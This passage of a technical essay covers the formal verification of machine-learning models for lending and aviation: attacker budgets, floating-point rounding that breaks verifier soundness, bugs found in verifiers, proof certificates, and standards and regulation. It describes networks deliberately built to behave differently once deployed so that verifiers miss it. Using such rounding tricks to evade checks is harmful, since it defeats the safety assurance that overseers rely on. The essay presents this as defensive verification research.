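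An attacker can be defined by a list of rules and a budget. Each rule specifies a variable, the values it applies to, the size of the change and its cost. For instance, understating debt by up to 1,000 dollars might cost 5 units, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can use this rule twice and hide up to 2,000 dollars. A proof against this attacker covers every combination of rules that the budget allows, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a budget of 15 or a change that isn't on the list.

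The need to look realistic can hold attackers back, but how much depends on how good the attack is. Sheatsley found that enforcing the rules of the domain raised models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%. Under the same kind of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues later achieved a success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60% in earlier work.

Controls outside the model are more dependable. If a lender checks marital status against a public register, an attacker can no longer use a false one, so the proof doesn't have to cover that change.

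## Whether the proof covers the software that runs

Verifiers usually treat a model as if it computed with exact numbers. The program that a lender runs stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so a property that holds for the exact model can fail for the program.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most machine learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 16,777,216 (which is $2^{24}$), only even whole numbers fit into this format, so 16,777,217 rounds back down to 16,777,216. Suppose a model adds up four terms and approves an application if the score is above 1:

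| Order of addition | Running totals | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 16,777,216, −16,777,216 | 1, 2, 16,777,218, 2 | approve |
| 16,777,216, 1, 1, −16,777,216 | 16,777,216, 16,777,216, 16,777,216, 0 | refuse |

In exact arithmetic, the sum is 2 in either order. Terms this large are unusual, but the same effect occurs on a smaller scale with ordinary numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while starting with 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6. If a lender refused every score above 0.6 and approved the rest, the order of addition would decide whether this applicant was approved.

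The lender often doesn't choose the order of the additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once.

### Sound in theory, unsound in use

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is sound in theory if the bounds it computes always contain the model's exact output, and sound in practice if they contain every output the deployed program might produce.

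Carefully designed verifiers round each lower limit down and each upper limit up, which guarantees that the interval contains the exact result. The interval also contains the program's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and with the same precision as the program. But the researchers prove that if the program may add the numbers in any order, some orders give a result outside the verifier's interval. In the example above, a verifier that follows the first row never has to round, so its interval contains only 2, while a program that follows the second row outputs 0.

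Linear bounds such as CROWN's don't help, because on a plain sum they reduce to the same interval calculation. A simple rule such as adding the largest numbers first doesn't help either, because it doesn't always give the lowest possible total. The researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

Someone can build a model that behaves differently once deployed. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, on such models. They ran the models at 32-bit and 64-bit precision, and in eight settings that combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. On one graphics processor setup, the same network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

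Every verifier missed the changed behaviour when it depended on precision. When it depended on the order of addition, all the verifiers passed the easiest test, four passed the middle one and none passed the hardest. The researchers attribute the four passes to luck, because those verifiers' methods do not guarantee them. The hardest test is also the most theoretical, because its network behaved normally in all eight settings and would fail only under orders of addition that none of those settings used.

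### How much rounding matters for ordinary models

These test networks were extreme by design. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the same problem in ordinary image classifiers. The verifier in question computes a number $L$ that limits how fast the gap between the top two scores can shrink as the input changes. If the gap at an input is $m$, the answer can't change within a distance $\varepsilon$ as long as

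$$m > L\,\varepsilon$$

This verifier uses exact arithmetic and has itself been formally verified, so any false result must come from rounding in the network. Murray found false results for all three 32-bit networks, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At 16-bit precision, false results appeared at changes of 0.0004 to 0.009. A search among real test images found no false results at the limits researchers normally use, which are 0.14 to 0.3 for these networks.

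The outcome was different when Murray chose weights that magnify rounding errors. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and the verifier's assessment of them barely changed, but the search refuted 24 of 9,549 proofs for handwritten digits and 7.9% of the proofs for a network that classifies colour photographs. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss failures. Rounding is therefore a minor risk for a lender that trains its own model, but it deserves more attention in a model from an untrusted supplier.

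Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, no matter how close they are, so no limit $L$ on the rate of change can account for it. Murray adds a term to the right-hand side, a proved limit on how far rounding can shift the scores anywhere within the distance $\varepsilon$. The stricter check rejected every result that the search had refuted, and on most networks it rejected few genuine proofs. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

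A similar allowance works for tree ensembles. By a standard result in numerical analysis, adding $n$ numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, gives an error of at most about

$$(n-1)\cdot 2^{-24}\cdot\big(|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|\big)$$

For 100 trees whose leaf values are between −0.5 and 0.5, this comes to about 0.0003. If a solver proves that the exact score stays at least that far below the limit, the program's score can't cross the limit, whatever order the program adds the values in. Few models would fail because of such a small allowance. The narrowest violation that Kumar reported for the earthquake models, a score of 0.012 where the limit was zero, is about 40 times as large.

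### Matching the program's arithmetic

A solver that uses exact arithmetic can also take a different branch of a tree than the software does. XGBoost stores a threshold of 0.42 as roughly 0.419999987, because 0.42 has no exact 32-bit form. An input of 0.41999998 is below the stored value, so the solver would send it left. XGBoost first rounds the input to 32 bits, which makes it equal to the threshold, and sends it right.

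Kumar converted thresholds, leaf values and inputs to 32-bit values before giving the model to the solver. If the thresholds are right, a proof over all real numbers covers every input the program can receive, since each 32-bit number is also a real number. A counterexample may not hold in the actual model, because the solver may pick a number that rounding moves across a threshold. Kumar therefore ran each counterexample through the actual model to check it.

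When the verdict is "proved", there is no counterexample to run, so neither step covers the rounding of the sum. This does not matter for the shaking rule. In the constrained XGBoost model, no single tree's output falls when shaking increases, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Each running total is therefore at least as high as before, provided the program adds the trees in the same order both times. This argument does not apply to the distance rule, so a proof of that rule requires an allowance like the one above.

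Monotonicity can still fail when one input enters a calculation twice. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, which often replaces the more costly sigmoid functions in neural networks:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, $x/(1+x)$ always rises with $x$ for $x \ge 0$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $x = 15$ gives 0.9375, but $x = 15.00000286$ gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up to about 16.00000381, so the denominator grows proportionally more than the numerator and the result falls.

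The most direct remedy is to verify the program's code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of their definite verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

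A more practical route is to use a quantised network, which represents its weights and intermediate values as small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and time. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available space. A thousand products of 8-bit numbers add up to at most about 16 million, well within the range of a 32-bit whole number. The network still rounds when it scales these totals down for the next layer, but a verifier can include that rounding as a fixed rule. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this kind of arithmetic as a way to get guarantees that hold in practice.

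If the software runs a quantised network, the proof must be about that network, because quantisation changes the function. Take the score $1 - 0.7x$, which stays above 0 for every $x$ up to 1.4. If the format stores weights only in steps of 0.25, the weight becomes 0.75, and the score at 1.4 is −0.05. A proof that the original score stays above 0 would be correct, but it would not apply to the quantised model.

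### Counterexamples close to the line

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a counterexample is valid. The annual competition for network verifiers used to allow a small tolerance on the property's constraints, including the limits on the inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could make two opposite answers correct. For example, the loan model with one bad dollar gives a score of exactly 1 at an income of 61,803.50 dollars, so no income up to that amount scores above 1. But an income of 61,803.50005 dollars scores 1.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, one tool could prove the property while another submitted this income as a counterexample, and both would earn points.

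Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class, which earns full points but doesn't count against other tools.

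The rule removes the contradiction caused by enlarged input limits. Some borderline cases remain unsettled because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and another program might round the same output to the other side of the threshold.

### Errors in the verifiers

The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing that a property holds raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. This strongly deters guessing but doesn't prevent it. One entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when an extensive search finds no violation, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. SobolBox reported 204 of them, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results for the tool.

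The count of wrong answers can understate or overstate how unsound a tool is. A false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The 955 errors counted against a tool called Agate came at least partly from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch false proofs without relying on other tools. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, each showing that a property was false, so any tool that reported one of these properties as proved was wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In one setting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of all nine false properties of the same network.

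Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled layers that average small patches of an image because it treated the patches as always lying edge to edge. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's errors had a different source, probably its use of an outside solver. In the 2023 competition, it had reported proofs for every vision transformer problem, and no other tool could produce a counterexample to expose an error.

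### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can instead output its proof for a separate program to check. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem into cases. For each final case, it lists multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

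The loan model's proof that no score exceeds 2 has four cases. For incomes between 61,803 and 61,804 dollars, the constraints are

$$s = x - 61{,}802.5, \qquad x \le 61{,}804, \qquad s > 2$$

Multiplying the first two by 1 and adding them gives $s \le 1.5$, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to do this arithmetic for each case and confirm that the cases cover the whole range. It doesn't have to do the hard part, which is finding the split and the multipliers.

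Marabou proved 113 properties of the aircraft networks, in proofs with more than 1.46 million final cases in total. The checker rejected the proofs of 77 cases, probably because of rounding inside Marabou. An SMT solver then confirmed each of these cases in under 20 seconds, so the verdicts were right even though parts of the proofs were wrong. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

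This means trusting the checker instead. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a replacement and formally proved it correct. Their checker doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks.

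In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier that writes proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers. An existing checker, Carcara, tests the proofs using arithmetic with as many digits as necessary. More than 99% passed. The verifier gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

The size of a proof is another obstacle, since it may contain many intermediate results that it never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes them and shortens proofs by 37% to 82% on average. The fastest verifiers use bound propagation, which requires a different kind of record. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to recompute the bounds on each unit and compare them with the verifier's, including those for each case of a branch-and-bound search. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification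 Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer propose a proof format that doesn't depend on any one verifier, and a checking method that they proved correct.

Certificates protect against errors in the search, but the proofs from Marabou and PICID do not cover the preprocessing that simplifies the network and property before the search. A preprocessing mistake could therefore lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem. Even a complete certificate for the network in exact arithmetic must be adjusted for rounding before it applies to the program that runs.

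## The check as a routine step before deployment

Teams normally test a model before they release it, and some researchers and standards bodies want them to verify it too. Kumar's cycle of training, verifying and repairing is one such proposal. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), published jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, presents formal methods as "complementary to other methods in order to increase trust" in a network. In aviation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a proposal to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics manufacturer. Collins put formal methods forward as an "anticipated means of compliance", which would let a manufacturer use a proof as evidence that a product meets a certification objective. None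 of these proposals would require a proof.

### Predicting when a bearing will wear out

EASA and Collins tried the idea in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) and published their report in April 2023. The model, a neural network for use in ground maintenance, estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. If the estimate is too high, a worn bearing may stay in service.

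Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned the requirements for this network into properties such as stability and monotonicity. Stability limits how far the estimate may move when the measurements change slightly. Monotonicity usually concerns a single number that rises while the others stay fixed, but here it concerns the whole sequence of values that a measurement takes during a time window.

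The requirements apply to every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the test data points so that existing tools could handle them efficiently. They left measuring how much this replacement loses to future work. For each local property, they used abstract interpretation, which can prove that no violation exists, and ran simulations to look for violations. A property remains undecided if the computed range is too wide for a proof and the simulations reveal no violation.

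EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the project gave "concrete evidence" that formal methods, with help from statistics, can be used to check stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Its summary of the results gives no count of proofs or timeouts, and it lists scalability as a problem that needs further work. EASA later made the stronger claim that the project had identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the network and its properties as a public test for verifiers, so outsiders can judge for themselves.

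Cofer limits the proposal to simple networks, which have a few numerical inputs with known minimum and maximum values. This excludes networks that take images as input. Cofer thinks more complex networks can't yet meet the objectives.

Collins also used Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

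### Four properties in an international standard

The ISO/IEC document is Part 2 of a series on the robustness of neural networks, and specialists call it ISO/IEC 24029-2. It is 23 pages long and describes three steps: define the system precisely, state the requirement in mathematical form, and apply a formal method. It covers four kinds of property:

| Property | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
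| Stability | whether the output stays the same while the inputs vary within a domain | an income change of up to 500 dollars never changes the decision |
| Sensitivity | how much the output varies, and which inputs cause this | an income change of 1% moves the score by at most 0.05 |
| Relevance | the order of the inputs by their influence on the output | income affects the score more than the postcode does |
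| Reachability | whether a system that acts on the network's output can get into certain states | a drone that follows the network's advice never hits an intruder |

This standard treats sensitivity as a matter of degree, whereas Ahmad and colleagues classify a model as either sensitive or not. A stability check assumes that someone already knows the right answer is roughly the same throughout the domain, and many papers leave this assumption unstated. Relevance is the hardest property to judge as pass or fail, because experts may accept two networks that rank their inputs differently. One option the standard suggests is for the experts to vote. A reachability proof also requires a model of the environment, and its conclusion may not hold if that model is inaccurate.

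Part 2 applies only to neural networks, so it does not cover a lender's XGBoost model, even though small tree ensembles are among the easiest models to verify.

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), which covers statistical methods, went out for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, a team would have to specify at the outset which perturbations the network should withstand, set thresholds and justify them. The team would later measure how much performance drops under each perturbation and under realistic combinations of them. The draft presents formal and statistical methods as complementary, since formal methods deal with local variations and statistical ones can explore a wider range of conditions.

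### Cheap attacks first, exact solvers last

Airbus provides the most detailed account of how a company might organise such checks. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) examined networks that replace a slow engineering simulation. Each network has two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units and uses 216 loads on an aircraft to predict the stress at 81 places in the aircraft's structure. Fast predictions could let an airline base maintenance on how each aircraft has been used instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet.

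Structural experts helped to set the property. Each load may change by up to 5%, independently of the others, and no predicted stress may then change by more than 5%. For stresses of 10 units or less, the limit is 1 unit. Airbus had previously checked this by trying random inputs near each test point, which was slow and incomplete. The new pipeline has three stages:

1. An attack program follows the slope of each output and tries to push it past its limit. If it succeeds for any of the 81 outputs, the point is unstable and needs no further work.
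2. CROWN computes linear bounds for the remaining points and proves as many as it can.
3. A MILP solver settles the rest exactly, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

Ducoffe and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 test points. Here are the results for two of their five networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and the other for 500:

| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Violated, found by attack | 442 (44.2%) | 448 (44.8%) |
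| Proved by CROWN | 554 (55.4%) | 529 (52.9%) |
| Proved by the MILP solver | 4 (0.4%) | 23 (2.3%) |
| Timeouts | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the whole pipeline | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the MILP method alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

All of this ran on an ordinary Apple processor. For the second network, leaving out the attack would have raised the time from 320 to 827 seconds, because the solver would have had to find every violation itself. Leaving out CROWN would have raised it to 580 seconds. Even with both, 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds.

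Almost half the points failed, but this doesn't mean that the network is wrong almost half the time. In a simple elastic structure, stress is a weighted sum of loads. Suppose one load adds 60 units and another subtracts 40, giving a stress of 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes $63 - 38 = 25$, an increase of 25%. A perfectly accurate model would therefore break the property too. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits are worth examining.

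The networks were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus intends to use. Training them for longer didn't make them more stable, so Ducoffe and colleagues are working on including stability in the training. They expect this to make verification slower, because the attack, the stage that needs the least computation, will find fewer violations and leave more points for the formal methods.

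### A procedure

Taken together, the standard, the aviation projects and Kumar's cycle support a procedure along these lines:

1. List the input variables and how far each can realistically change, with a reason for each limit, such as the accuracy of a gauge.
2. Write the properties with people who know the subject, and try each one on a case where the right behaviour is known. The sum of two loads above would have taken an engineer a minute.
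3. Search for violations with random inputs and attacks. Every violation found this way saves the verifier work.
4. Run a fast incomplete verifier on what is left, then an exact solver. For a small tree ensemble, the team can go straight to the solver.
5. Show the counterexamples to the same experts and have them decide whether the model or the property is at fault. If they relax the property, they should write down why. Otherwise a team under pressure can keep loosening it until the model passes.
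6. Repair the model and verify all the properties again, including those it passed before, since a repair can break them. Test its accuracy again too.
7. Record the exact version of the model, the properties, the limits, the version of the verifier and every verdict, including the unknowns.
8. Repeat the check after each retraining.

The last step is necessary because a proof applies to particular parameter values, and retraining changes them. A model retrained on almost the same data may make almost the same predictions and still violate a property that the previous model satisfied. But the team can reuse the properties, limits and scripts, so later checks should take much less effort than the first.

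Other changes call for a new check. EASA's *Concept Paper*, the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, lists the objectives that apply again after each kind of change. If a developer adapts a trained model to a new task by training it further, all 15 objectives for the learning process apply again. If the model stays the same but is used at another airport, 12 of them do. If only the hardware or software that runs it changes, the learning objectives stay satisfied, but the developer has to show again that the model was implemented correctly.

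### When the solver runs out of time

A timeout does not prove that a property holds, so a team should decide before the first run which properties must have a proof. Where one failure could do serious harm, it makes sense to treat an "unknown" result like a violation and hold the release until someone resolves it.

The team also has to report unknowns. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 applicants and gets 900 proofs, 40 violations and 60 timeouts. The share of applicants whose decision is stable is between 90% and 96%. If the lender leaves out the timeouts and reports 900 out of 940, or about 96%, it presents the best case as the result.

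In the Airbus results, every point where the attack found no violation turned out to be stable. Unknowns still can't reliably be counted as passes for other models, because SoundnessBench contains violations that standard attacks have trouble finding.

If a check times out, more time or a different verifier may produce an answer. Otherwise, the team can split the problem. Suppose the check of a threshold rule times out over incomes from 0 to 100,000 dollars. The lender divides the range into ten bands and proves the rule in all but the band from 60,000 to 70,000 dollars, where the check still times out. The lender can then use the model in the nine proved bands and have a person review the other applicants. The same split leaves a larger gap for monotonicity in income, because the nine proofs don't show that scores above 70,000 dollars are in the right order relative to those below 60,000.

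The lender could also prove the property for smaller changes, or train a simpler model and measure how much accuracy is lost. If none of this works, it can test the model on random inputs. If 30,000 random inputs contain no violation, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.01% of inputs drawn in the same way violate the property. This may be enough protection against typing errors in an application form, but not against an attacker who searches for violations.

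### What the law and certification require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. It doesn't require proofs, but Article 9 does require testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

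European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the law presumes that the provider meets the corresponding requirement. The European committee responsible for AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, but that alone doesn't give the document that legal effect.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for aviation in November 2025 in response to the same part of the AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

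EASA's guidance sets objectives and mostly leaves the method open. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that formal methods for neural networks "are being explored" as acceptable evidence. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes a two-year project to find practical methods. One of the project's three tasks concerned robustness and stability, and EASA intended ForMuLA's results as an input to it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators still give no guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

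The industry's own standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has been working on the standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, now due on December 31.

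Aviation grades software by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level D (minor). The first edition of the new standard will cover only levels C and D, so it cannot be used to approve the functions for which a proof would be most useful. In research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) explore an alternative for level A in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Under this approach, the developer would have to argue that the system does what its users need, is built correctly and has no harmful side effects.

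The FAA itself proceeds case by case. It expects developers to state requirements for a model's sensitivity, meaning the change in output when an input changes, and to supply evidence. Either a verifier or tests could provide that evidence. The FAA agreed on a method of compliance for a small network from Collins that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins submitted: a description of the network and its intended use, training details, and test results. The function is at level D, and the list includes no proofs.

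### Is it worth doing every time?

For small tabular models, the computation required is hardly an obstacle, as Kumar's checks and those with SViM showed. The result is also easy to use, since a loan officer who can't read a formula can still judge a concrete counterexample.

Another reason for the check is that test coverage, a common measure of software testing, doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers normally make sure that their tests exercise every part of a program. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the units of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while showing almost nothing.

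The check mainly requires people's time, because someone has to decide what the model must never do. The Airbus property shows that even experts can set limits that a perfect model would break. But careful testing also requires someone to define a failure, and a lender who retrains a model every month can spread that work over many versions. A team that builds a model for one short study has much less to gain.

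Scale is a harder objection to answer. Verifiers have improved since 2023, when Cofer put the limit at a few numerical inputs, but vision transformers and language models are still hard to verify. A team could choose a smaller model that is easier to verify, but may lose accuracy that matters more than the proof. For a large network, the realistic routine is to run attacks and statistical tests, and to reserve formal checks for small components.

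One could argue that attacks are enough for small models too. At Airbus, the attack found every violation in about 11 seconds, and the remaining five minutes on the second network only confirmed that there were no others. On Kumar's earthquake model, however, the solver found violations that a huge grid of test runs had missed. Tree ensembles have no slopes for an attack to follow, so the case for an exact solver is stronger for them than for smooth neural networks. In both cases, nobody could have known without the solver whether the attack or the grid had missed anything.

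The most serious worry is that people will read too much into a pass. Paul and colleagues argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses, because hazards also arise from how it interacts with other components and its surroundings. A team can reduce the risk of misreading by reporting "no income change of up to 500 dollars alters the decision" instead of "formally verified", and by printing the model's accuracy next to it. This helps only if later summaries keep those limits, since a manager or customer may see nothing else.

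The check seems worth making routine when a model has a modest number of meaningful variables and somebody can name a few things it must never do. Lending, insurance and some engineering models fit that description.

### Proposals, demonstrations and regular use

Most of the evidence so far concerns what verifiers can do rather than how companies use them. ForMuLA was a demonstration, and Kumar's study was research on past data. The ISO/IEC standard shows that a committee agreed on a method, but not how many teams follow it.

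Airbus comes closest to using the check regularly, and it has released its pipeline as open-source software so that others can adapt it. Ducoffe and colleagues write that analyses like theirs are helping to improve the models intended for maintenance, but they don't report that a model has to pass the check before it goes into service.

No lender, insurer or manufacturer is publicly known to formally verify every new version of a model before release. Some may do so privately, but they would have little reason to publish the counterexamples, since each one shows a fault in their own model.
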